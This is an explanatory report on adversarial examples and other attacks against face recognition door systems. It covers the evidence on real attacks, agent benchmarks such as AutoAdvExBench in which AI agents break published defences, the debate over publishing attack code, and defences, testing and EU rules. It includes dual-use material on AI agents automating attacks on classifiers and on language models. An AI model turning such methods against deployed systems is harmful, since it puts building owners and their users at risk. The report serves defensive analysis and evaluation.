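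The survey is good evidence that practitioners in general rarely knew of such attacks in 2022, but it is much weaker evidence about face recognition, because only 5.7% of the respondents, about eight people, gave computer vision as their organisation's area. If 30% of such organisations had noticed an attack on a face recognition system, a random group of eight would still include none of them about 6% of the time ($0.7^8 \approx 0.06$). If only 10% had noticed one, that would happen 43% of the time. Probably not all eight organisations worked on face recognition, which weakens the evidence further.

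Some of the nine vague answers could also refer to evasion attacks. One further respondent reported seeing evasion during a penetration test, which is an authorised exercise. Those who considered evasion irrelevant to their work most often said that attackers couldn't reach the data, that their use of the system ruled it out, or that nobody would have a motive. These arguments are reasonable, but practitioners who believe them are also less likely to look for an attack.

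### What can the missing cases prove?

MITRE's exercise shows that adversarial examples can work on real face recognition systems. The lack of recorded cases elsewhere is weak evidence that they usually fail, because a successful attack could easily go unrecorded.

When a door accepts an intruder as an employee, the log shows an ordinary match under the employee's name. For the case to become public, somebody has to notice that the employee wasn't there, work out that the intruder fooled the model and did not just borrow a card, and then publish the finding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that owners notice 20% of such entries, identify the method in 25% of those, and publish 10% of the cases they identify. Then the share of attacks that becomes public is

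$$0.2 \times 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.005$$

or one in 200. If 100 attacks had succeeded and each had this chance independently, there would be a 61% probability that none was public. It would take about 600 attacks to bring that probability down to 5%. On these assumptions, the lack of recorded cases is fairly good evidence against thousands of successful attacks, but hardly any evidence against a few dozen.

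Financial fraud is easier to discover than unauthorized entry because money goes missing and somebody investigates. This may be why the best-documented crimes involve tax invoices and unemployment benefits. An intruder who copies documents at an office and leaves may never give anyone a reason to check the entry log. The records therefore probably understate the number of attacks of all kinds on door systems, including crude ones.

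Intruders may not need adversarial examples, so even a complete record with no such crimes would not show that the attack fails. They can follow an employee in, use stolen credentials or exploit a software flaw like the misconfigured server. If they control the camera's data, they can inject a video, and the tools for that have been cheap for years. Caixin Global's *Investigation Reveals Your Face Worth Just 7 Cents to Scammers in China* (2020) reported that software for animating photos to fool face scans cost 35 yuan, about $5.

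The lack of recorded attacks with adversarial examples is mainly evidence of what criminals currently prefer, which depends on what other routes are open. An owner who has installed turnstiles to stop people following each other in, protected the cameras against injected data and added good liveness detection has closed some of the routes that criminals may be using instead. The lack of recorded attacks elsewhere is therefore less reassuring for that building than for one where an intruder can walk in behind an employee.

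## Do open code and AI agents make attacks easier to tailor?

Tailoring an adversarial example to one system takes skilled work, which is one reason criminals may prefer simpler methods. Free code already reduces that work, and AI agents, which are language models that can write and run programs by themselves, can reduce it further. But the best evidence on agents comes from tests in which they had the target's own code, which an intruder at a door normally doesn't have.

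### What the public libraries are for

CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) are free collections of attack code, intended mainly for people to test models they already have. Foolbox's developers present it as a tool for benchmarking robustness, and IBM's ART includes defences as well as attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a newer toolkit that also relates test results to NIST's guidance and the EU's AI Act, a feature that helps vendors with compliance but does not help intruders.

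Shared libraries are valuable because testers easily get attacks wrong, and a badly programmed attack makes a weak model look strong. *AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the inventors' own code. Each implementation was allowed at most 2,000 passes through the model and was scored on how close it came to the smallest perturbations that any of the attacks found. In one test, the same attack scored 90.9% in its inventors' version and 26% in a library's version, largely because the two had different default settings. The study also found five programming errors, some of which made the attack crash.

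These scores are useful for testing a model but are a poor guide to what would work at a door. An intruder doesn't need the smallest possible perturbation, and the camera probably won't capture a very small one. Cinà and colleagues also counted any wrong answer as a success, whereas an impersonator needs a match with an enrolled person.

### What the libraries leave unsolved

An outsider who downloads a library still lacks the model that controls the door. All 102 implementations use gradients, so the user has to supply a model to compute them on. An outsider can supply only a surrogate, and the resulting attack may not transfer to the door's model. The library also doesn't include the door's match threshold or show how its software crops a face.

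He also gets very little feedback. One way to measure this is in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Seeing an outcome that had probability $p$ provides

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits of information. If an intruder has a 3% chance of getting in, each rejection had a probability of 0.97 and gives him about 0.044 bits. A hundred rejections give him about 4.4 bits, if his chance stays the same. In the linear example with 10,000 pixels, a single gradient reveals the sign of every weight, which is up to 10,000 bits. The attacks in the libraries work so well in the laboratory partly because they receive this much information at every step.

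Gradient-based attacks normally produce exact pixel values, but in a physical setting, a software library can't make a camera record those values, as the patches on RAND's jeep showed.

### Can an AI agent break a published defence?

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents could break published defences against adversarial examples. Security researchers do this work and write papers about it, so a very good score would mean that agents could do real research in the field.

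Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for defences to test and found 211 that proposed clearly different defences and came with code. They got the code from 46 of these papers (22%) working. The rest of the code would not run after a few hours of effort, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. They add that this doesn't make the other papers wrong, since in many cases they couldn't install the right software.

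Broken code hinders attackers too. Just over half of the papers in Apruzzese and colleagues' review came with source code. If 22% of that code ran, about 11% of the papers would have code that works without repairs. This is a rough guess, because the two figures come from different sets of papers and attack code may be in better condition than defence code.

Some of the 46 papers had more than one working implementation, for a total of 51. Carlini and colleagues added 24 teaching versions from a Google self-study course, which rewrites known defences to make them as easy as possible to analyse.

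For each defence, an agent could use the paper, the source code, a working version of the model and 1,000 images. It succeeded if it altered the images within a fixed limit and reduced the model's accuracy to less than half of its original value. It had unlimited attempts. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built an agent specifically for the task, which it worked through in stages.

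| Agent | Research code broken | Teaching versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The teaching versions implement defences from the same research literature, so the gap between the columns probably comes more from untidy code than from stronger defences. Old software was a particular problem. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The agents kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. The best single model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, broke 11 of the 51 research implementations (22%), or 11 of 35 (31%) if those 16 are left out.

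The agent's failures mostly came early. It got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and computed gradients for 22 of them. Giving it the paper describing a defence didn't help, because it usually got stuck before the description could be useful. Sometimes having the paper made it do worse. These results fit the view of Sophos's head of AI that engineering is the part of an attack that takes the most resources.

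Newer models did much better on research code, with Sonnet 3.7 falling between Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4. On the teaching versions, Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 were nearly equal, so a test using only those versions would have missed most of the improvement.

Running the agent with Sonnet 3.5 cost only about $0.51 per defence. It succeeded 13% of the time, so each broken defence cost roughly $4, including failed attempts. These figures exclude the time researchers spent finding code that ran and building the agent, and that time was surely worth far more.

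These percentages don't measure the chance of getting through a door. The agents had white-box access, set exact pixel values and needed only to make the model wrong half the time, with any kind of error counting. They didn't have to deal with a camera, liveness detection or a limit on attempts.

A vendor's own testers have the model, its source code and unlimited attempts, which an intruder has only if the model leaks or can be extracted from a device. An agent that is good at this benchmark would therefore help a vendor check its defences more directly than it would help an outsider get past them, but only if the vendor runs such tests.

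### What newer agents can do

The models tested in AutoAdvExBench are old by late 2026, and there don't seem to be published scores for their successors. Results on related tasks suggest current agents would do considerably better.

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can take the code and data from a scientific paper, install what is needed, run the code and answer questions about the results. The best score was around 20% when the benchmark was created. By December 2025 it was 95%, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The rise from 78% to 95% came from correcting the grading and removing a task whose data was no longer online.

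In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then fixed more errors, removed tasks that agents could solve by shortcuts and added new ones. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in the revised version, and several others missed only one. Agents also did well on a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from fields that the original benchmark didn't cover. However, CORE-Bench includes only code that people had already managed to run. Carlini and colleagues likewise kept only papers with working code, which were 22% of their total, so the near-perfect scores don't show that agents could get the other 78% to work.

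Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. They did not limit the sample to papers with code known to work, and deliberately included two that an earlier check had not reproduced perfectly. The sessions without an agent took 2.1 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit and none with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it.

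The participants were also authors on the paper, and the study had no independent check that the reproduced results were correct. It covered machine learning and social science in general and included no attacks on classifiers. Still, it is good evidence that getting other people's code to run, an obstacle that stopped many agents in AutoAdvExBench, has become much easier.

*Claudini* (2026) reports that agents also improved on published attack algorithms for language models, but that they did much worse without a library of earlier methods. If the same is true for images, open libraries will become more useful to both attackers and testers as agents improve.

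### How much cheaper does an attack on a door become?

An agent speeds up only the part of the work that consists of software. Suppose that preparing an attack takes 10 days, six of them spent on code and four on everything that involves the building and the people in it. If an agent makes the coding $s$ times as fast, the total in days is

$$T = \frac{6}{s} + 4$$

If coding is 2.1 times faster, as in the reproduction experiment, the total drops to 6.9 days. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take four days. The split between coding and other work is invented, and an attack that is mostly coding would speed up more.

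Cheaper preparation can make an attack worthwhile even when the attack is no more likely to succeed. Suppose getting into an office is worth $50,000 to an intruder and his chance of success is 3%, so an attempt is worth $1,500 on average before costs. If preparation costs $5,000, the attack isn't worth trying. If an AI agent cuts that cost to $500, he gains $1,000 on average.

In the earlier example, a guard or an alarm catches the intruder after 10% of failed tries. A single try has a 97% chance of failing, so his risk of being caught is 0.97 × 0.1, or 9.7%. With that risk included, the attack is again not worth trying if being caught would cost him more than about $10,300, as an arrest would for most people. An agent doesn't reduce this risk, so supervision of the entrance accounts for a larger share of the deterrent as preparation gets cheaper.

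Agents could also make it possible to prepare many versions of an attack on different surrogates with little effort. Using many such versions greatly raised the success rate in the study of deepfake detectors. However, an intruder could try only a few of them at a door that limits attempts.

If AI agents do lead to more attacks on face recognition, the attacks will probably appear in face checks on users' own phones before they appear at office doors. With a phone check, nobody is watching, the attacker can often try again, and nearly all of the work is in software.

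### Should researchers publish attack code?

Since the same code serves testers and attackers, researchers disagree about how much of it to release. One argument for openness is that it makes mistakes in research much easier to find. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty defences that passed peer review but that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Anyone who had relied on one of them would have had no protection from it. The errors that Cinà and colleagues found in attack libraries could also have gone unnoticed if the code had been secret.

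The argument against publication is that it reduces the work attackers have to do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out when publication is likely to help attackers more than defenders, and when the reverse is likely. The paper was a response to a 2019 dispute over GPT-2, a language model. The AI company OpenAI had held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and released their version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against misuse.

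Shevlane and Dafoe point out that these arguments come from computer security, where they often hold. Publishing a software bug tends to help defenders more than attackers, because the company can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, and attackers would quite likely have found the bug anyway.

Their counterexample is a method, published by a researcher in 2003, for deriving a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and existing locks could not be updated remotely. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing flaws was normal in his own field, computer security.

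Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about AI research in general, but their conditions can be applied to adversarial examples at a door.

| Publication helps defenders more if | How this applies at a door |
|---|---|
| Attackers would learn the method anyway | True of the basic methods, which have been public for over a decade, but less so of a new attack on a particular product |
| The publication leaves attackers a lot of work | True of general libraries, which don't supply the target's model, feedback or physical setting |
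| Defenders didn't already know about the problem | Vendors probably know, but many building owners may not |
| An effective fix exists | Nobody has a complete fix for the model, but the rest of the system can make up for some of its weakness |
| The fix is cheap to spread | Depends on whether the vendor can update readers remotely or has to replace them |

They tentatively conclude that publication will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases where AI research could be misused, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which are very hard to change. This applies less to doors, because an owner can add a card reader or raise the classifier's threshold without changing people's habits. But a flaw in thousands of installed readers could still take years to fix, much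 like the master-key flaw.

Researchers often defend publishing an attack by saying that one more paper adds little to thousands of others. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because anyone in the field can make it. They think researchers should ask what would happen if the whole field made the same choice.

On these conditions, the case for publishing general libraries and the code of defences looks strong, because they help expose false claims and leave most of an intruder's problem unsolved. Publishing a working attack on a named product that its vendor can't fix is much closer to publishing the master key. The team that tested traffic signs on four cars took a middle course, reporting its results to the manufacturers without publicly naming the vulnerable car. Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest that researchers could put more effort into defensive tools and release those more widely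 than the attack.

AI agents complicate another compromise, publishing the paper but keeping the code private. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it themselves. Code matters most to the less skilled among them, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. If an agent could turn a paper into working code, less skilled people could get the code that way too, and withholding it would offer much less protection.

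It isn't clear whether agents can do this for image attacks. In the first version of AutoAdvExBench, agents got nothing useful from the papers, but the models tested were from early 2025 or earlier and usually got stuck before a paper could have helped. CORE-Bench doesn't settle the question either, because it gives agents the original code.

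## What defences and tests can show

If AI agents make attacks cheaper to prepare, owners will depend more on their defences. A vendor can train the model to resist adversarial examples, and both vendor and owner can strengthen the rest of the system. Tests can show whether these measures work, but most tests cover less than a buyer might assume.

### Training a model on attacks

The best-established way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model while training it and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. Researchers write this as a minimax problem:

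$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner problem, the attacker's, is to find the perturbation $\delta$ within the limit $\epsilon$ that maximises the loss $J$ for an image $x$ with label $y$. The outer problem, the developer's, is to choose the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the training images.

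Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large deep network, so developers approximate the solution by taking several small gradient steps on every image. With ten steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. Robust models also tend to need more parameters and more data, which increases the computation further.

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered images because it discourages the model from using patterns that are informative but easy to reverse. Suppose a classifier must separate two groups of images, and each of 10,000 pixels has an average brightness of 0.505 in one group and 0.495 in the other. Each pixel also varies independently by about 0.1 from image to image, so a classifier using a single pixel is right only 52% of the time. A classifier that adds up all 10,000 is right almost every time, but an attacker can make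 it wrong almost every time by shifting each pixel 0.01 toward the other group's average.

Suppose the pictures also contain one bold feature that is right 95% of the time and that the attacker can't change within the limit. A robust model has to rely on the bold feature and ignore the faint pixels. It is then right 95% of the time with or without an attack, and its ordinary accuracy is 5 percentage points lower than it would be if it used the faint pixels. Raff and colleagues describe the same trade-off in real models.

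RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, tests every entry with the same set of strong attacks. Its best-known task is to sort small colour photos into ten categories. In 2024 a leading model that used adversarial training labelled about 94% of the unaltered photos correctly, but only about 74% when a white-box attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. An ordinary model gets almost none right under the same attack, so adversarial training helps a great deal but does not stop every attack.

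Door owners probably won't get the same benefit from adversarial training, because it covers perturbations within a chosen limit and a pair of glasses changes some pixels by far more. If the training also makes the face model less accurate, the model will reject more employees when the operator holds the false match rate at 1 in 10,000.

### Why did so many defences fail?

Many published defences looked strong only because their inventors tested them with attacks that couldn't work. A common cause is gradient masking, where the defence hides the gradient that an attack follows but doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

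For example, a defence might round every pixel to black or white before the model receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a standard attack makes no progress. The tester could report near-perfect robustness. But pixels close to mid-grey still flip after a small change, and an attacker who knew about the rounding would target them.

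In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine recently accepted defences relied on effects of this kind. The adaptive attacks they designed for those seven broke six completely and one partly.

Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Adversarial Machine Learning* and set out what a sound evaluation needs. Testers should use strong adaptive attacks, describe the settings, and avoid mistaking gradient masking for robustness. They should also report accuracy on unaltered and attacked images, and state how many queries and how much computation the attacker had.

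Testers can easily run some checks on their own attacks. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace any picture with any other, so the success rate should rise to 100%. If it stops at 60%, the attack is faulty, and its results at smaller limits are not evidence of security. A white-box attack should also do at least as well as a black-box one, because the tester has more information about the classifier.

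At a door, an adaptive tester must also account for liveness detection. A test that used only disguises designed for the recognition model would make the system look more secure than it is. The tester should also try disguises that match slightly less well but are more likely to pass as live.

Some researchers try to prove that no attack within a given limit can succeed, a property called certified robustness. The proof is easy for the linear classifier from the start of the report. An image that scores 0.4 below the cut-off can't cross it if each pixel changes by less than 0.004, about one brightness level, whatever method the attacker uses. Proofs for deep networks are much harder, and a proof about small changes to every pixel doesn't cover an attack that uses a pair of glasses.

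NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks on classifiers and other predictive models into evasion, poisoning, and privacy attacks (which extract information). It also distinguishes them by the attacker's goals, capabilities, and knowledge. NIST considers three kinds of defence against evasion to have proved resilient: adversarial training, formal proofs, and randomized smoothing, which combines a model's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. All three reduce accuracy or require more computation.

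### Should a firm secure the system first?

Raff and colleagues argue that most firms should start with the system. They distinguish robustness, which is a property of the model, from security, which also depends on how the firm maintains, checks and deploys the model. They cite an earlier survey in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

Their break-even formula, which earlier left out the cost of training, can include it as a premium $D$. If every error costs $c$ and the firm spreads the premium over $N$ decisions, a robust model pays for itself when

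$$c\,N\,(pA - z) \ge D$$

where $p$ is again the share of inputs that are attacks, $A$ the ordinary model's accuracy and $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If $z$ is larger than $pA$, the robust model loses money however many decisions it makes.

Vendors have a better reason than building owners to pay for robustness because they can spread the cost over more decisions. Suppose that rejecting an employee costs $1, a break-in costs $10,000, and one entry in 100,000 is an attack. The ordinary model is 99% accurate and the robust one 97%. If every attack beats the ordinary model and 3% beat the robust one, the robust model saves about 7.7 cents per entry. A building with 500,000 entries a year would save $38,500 annually and take 26 years to recover an extra cost of $1 million. A vendor serving 100 such buildings could recover it in just over three months if customers paid for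 the full benefit.

If only a tenth of attacks beat the ordinary model, the robust model would lose money for everybody, because its extra rejections would cost more than the break-ins it prevented. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a vendor needs a measured attack rate to justify the expense. The owner of a single building can usually make cheaper and more certain gains by improving the rest of the system.

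### Liveness detection and its error rates

Liveness detection protects against attacks presented to the camera. The ISO/IEC 30107 standards define two error rates for it. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it flags as attacks. As with false matches and false non-matches, lowering one rate raises the other.

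*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's tests of 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on images of about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations. The table gives the best result on still images for each kind of impersonation attack. NIST did not disclose the attacks that few developers could detect.

| Attack | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine images are flagged | Genuine images flagged when 1% of attacks are missed |
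|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Photo on paper or a screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with edges and hands out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed, type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed, type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed, type 4 | 13% | 20% |

No single algorithm achieved all of these results, because the best one differed from row to row. The miss rates in the middle column average about 2.4% over all the attack images, but the 13% is more informative because an intruder can choose the method that works best.

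The right-hand column shows how stricter settings affect genuine users. At a building with 2,000 entries a day, wrongly flagging 1% of them means 20 false alarms. Even the best algorithm would raise about 400 false alarms a day if it were set to miss only 1% of type 4 attacks.

Error rates rose for every algorithm, in some cases sharply, when the edges of the photo and the attacker's hands were out of view, probably because the algorithms had relied partly on those clues. Many algorithms did better with video than with a single image. The combined scores of four of the more accurate algorithms were better than the best single algorithm at detecting every kind of impersonation attack.

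The test could overstate the protection at a door, because the attacks were all publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them, and nobody adapted an attack to a particular algorithm. It could also understate the protection, because the algorithms were given only stored colour images. A door reader can add infrared or depth sensors, or prompt the visitor to turn their head, and Ngan and colleagues tested none of these.

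Liveness detection can also miss an intruder who wears glasses with an adversarial pattern, because the face behind the glasses is live. The check has to flag the glasses as an attempt to deceive, and a good score against masks and photos doesn't show that it can.

A later test by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) covered 21 systems and set a limit of 3% on rejecting genuine users. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, one system that asked nothing of the user caught every attack and met the limit on two of three phones, while another caught every attack but exceeded the limit on all three. The same software can therefore reject genuine users at different rates on different cameras. Paravision, a vendor in DHS's 2025 test, says DHS found that some systems that ask users to perform an action had higher error rates for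 older people. An owner choosing such a system should test it with the people who will use the door.

### Protecting the camera's data

A liveness check offers little protection against a convincing injected video. The reader can prevent many injection attacks by cryptographically signing the camera's data, so that the system can reject any data without a valid signature. Enclosed wiring and an alarm that sounds when somebody opens the case make the camera harder to get at.

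Protecting the data path, for example by having the camera sign its images, is easier at a door than on a visitor's own phone. A door's owner can choose and inspect the hardware, while software on personal devices can't readily distinguish a virtual camera from a physical one, as Ngan and colleagues point out. This protection doesn't stop a mask or a printed photo, because a genuine camera will sign images of those too. Genuine users barely notice the protection at a fixed reader, but a phone-based system may turn away people with old or modified phones.

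### Limits, cards, staff and records

Other defences make an attack harder to repeat or easier to notice. None of them requires a better model.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Cost to genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and alerts on failed attempts | Trial and error at the door | A disguise that works first time | Occasional lockouts |
| Less detailed feedback | Attacks that use the score to improve a disguise | Attacks prepared entirely on a surrogate | Not knowing why the door stayed shut |
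| Card or code | Outsiders who have only a disguise | Borrowed or stolen cards and shared codes | Forgotten cards and codes |
| Staff at the entrance | Conspicuous disguises and people who follow others in | Replaced camera data and plausible strangers | Queues and awkward questions |
| Logging and review | Repeated misuse, once somebody finds it | A single entry that looks ordinary | Less privacy |
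| Updates | Known flaws and attacks fitted to the old model | New attacks | Sometimes having to enrol again |

Requiring a card helps even when nobody attacks the model. In the earlier example with 420 people enrolled, it cuts a stranger's chance of a match from about 4% to 0.01%, because he then has to match the cardholder rather than anyone enrolled. An employee who lends a card to an accomplice removes part of this protection, though the accomplice still has to match that employee's face.

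Hiding the similarity score has little downside at a door, and it removes the information that the attack in *Breaking High Confidence* relied on. An owner should check that outsiders can't read scores through the face reader's screen, its network connection or an exposed log. The device can still show prompts such as "move closer" or "too dark", as long as they depend on image quality and not on how well the face matches.

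Alerts work only if people act on them. Suppose an alert catches every attack but also flags 1% of genuine entries. With 2,000 entries a day and one attack in every 100,000 entries, the guard gets 20 false alarms a day and a real one every 50 days. Only about one alert in 1,000 is real, and after a few weeks most guards would probably stop looking closely. An alert that goes off less often, such as one for an employee entering twice without leaving, might catch fewer attacks but get more attention.

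Stricter checks also send more people to the fallback, such as a guard, a phone call or a side door. If the guard lets in 20 rejected employees every morning, an intruder may find it easier to pose as another one than to fool the camera. The fallback therefore needs its own identity check.

After a model update, earlier tests no longer describe the product in use. The new model can stop an attack fitted to the old one, but it can also bring new weaknesses. Templates from the old and new models usually aren't comparable, so the operator has to make new ones from stored photos or ask everyone to enrol again.

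### What does a test with no successful attacks prove?

Less than it seems to. If each attempt has a true success rate $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If all 100 attempts in a test fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate is 2.95%. The tester can therefore rule out a success rate much above 3% at that confidence level, but not one of 2%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit, except when the number is small.

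| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At 95% confidence, 42 attempts without a successful attack are enough to show that the success rate is below the 7% limit in NIST's guidelines for presentation attacks. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts, all unsuccessful. Testers can make that many comparisons between stored photos, but hardly anyone could put 30,000 disguised people in front of a camera.

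The attempts also have to be independent. If a laboratory tries each of 10 masks 10 times, and repeat tries with the same mask always give the same result, the 100 attempts count as only 10. Even if none of the masks worked, up to 26% of similar masks might. This arithmetic also doesn't cover kinds of attack that the laboratory didn't try.

Reports of injection tests often leave out the number of attempts. SecurityBrief US's *iProov tech earns top rating for injection attack defence* (2026) describes an assessment by an accredited laboratory. The vendor, iProov, says in *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* that its product blocked every attack over 40 days and falsely rejected 1.3% of genuine users. If there was one independent attempt a day, an attack success rate of 7% would still be plausible, while 100 a day would lower the limit to less than 0.1%.

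CEN/TS 18099 is the European specification for these tests. The scope in *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), from the Swedish standards institute SIS, includes tests with genuine users, which matter because a system that rejected everybody would also block every attack. The scope excludes presentation attacks and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms, such as secure chips, so a product could pass and still accept a printed mask or have a flaw in the cryptography that protects its camera's data.

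More vendors are taking these tests. Burt counted eight that had passed an independent assessment by September (*Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia’s local IAD provider*, 2026). A month later, Burt reported another test in which no attack succeeded (*IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, 2026). Oz Forensics reported zero errors of both kinds in a 2025 test (Biometric Update, *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*). Vendors have little reason to announce failures, so perfect public scores don't show how the average product would do.

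Biometric Update (2026) reports in *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* that an international standard for injection tests should follow in 2027. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that DHS is also extending its tests of remote identity checks to deepfakes and AI-generated documents. Neither effort will test the system installed at a particular building's door.

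A buyer can learn more from the full test report than from a certificate. The most useful details are how many different masks or videos the laboratory used, how much the testers knew about the defence, and how many genuine users the system rejected at the same threshold.

### Why accuracy scores are a poor guide

Vendors often advertise their rank in NIST's face recognition accuracy tests, but the impostors in these tests are all zero-effort ones.

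Two algorithms can have identical accuracy but very different resistance to attack. Suppose each controls a door that opens at a score of 0.6, and each gives a stranger a score of 0.1 against an employee's photo. At each door, the stranger wears a disguise designed for that door's algorithm. His score rises to 0.3 at the first door and 0.8 at the second, so only the second opens. An accuracy test would not reveal this difference, because it doesn't include people wearing such disguises.

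High accuracy still helps security indirectly, because it lets the operator set a stricter threshold without rejecting many employees. An impersonator then has to raise the match score further. But Singal reported that the leading algorithms are now very close in accuracy, so a buyer has little reason to choose between them by rank.

### Does the EU AI Act cover face recognition at doors?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. But most doors that use face recognition don't seem to count as high-risk.

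The relevant category in Annex III of the Act is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. According to the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, this category does not cover access to homes, secure areas of office buildings or critical electricity facilities. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system at a power plant door that compares each visitor with everyone allowed in. This is a one-to-many search, but the Commission excludes it, apparently because the visitor knowingly steps up to the camera.

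Similar technology can be high-risk in another setting. Under the draft, wall and ceiling cameras that recognise passers-by count as remote identification, as does a border gate that checks a traveller against a passport photo and a criminal database at the same time.

An access-control system at a power plant could also be high-risk if it were a "safety component" of critical infrastructure. The draft excludes components designed only to prevent damage by third parties, which probably include systems that only keep intruders out. The case is less clear for a system that keeps untrained workers away from dangerous equipment. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety.

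For systems that do fall under Annex III, the amendment moved the start of their duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One reason given in the regulation is delays in preparing technical standards. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). They won't be legally binding, but authorities will use them as a starting point.

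EU rules are more specific about some online identity checks. According to *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026), qualified trust service providers, which provide legally recognised electronic signatures and similar services, face a deadline at the end of 2026 for biometric testing that covers presentation attacks, injection attacks and matching accuracy. The rules don't apply to an office door, but an owner could ask a vendor for the same three kinds of evidence.

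Owners can also write Article 15's requirements into a purchase contract. In its draft, the Commission expects some operators of critical infrastructure to write the Act's high-risk rules into their contracts even where the law doesn't oblige them to. The contract would need to specify which attacks the vendor has to test against, how many attempts are enough and who pays for a new test after an update, because Article 15 doesn't set these terms.
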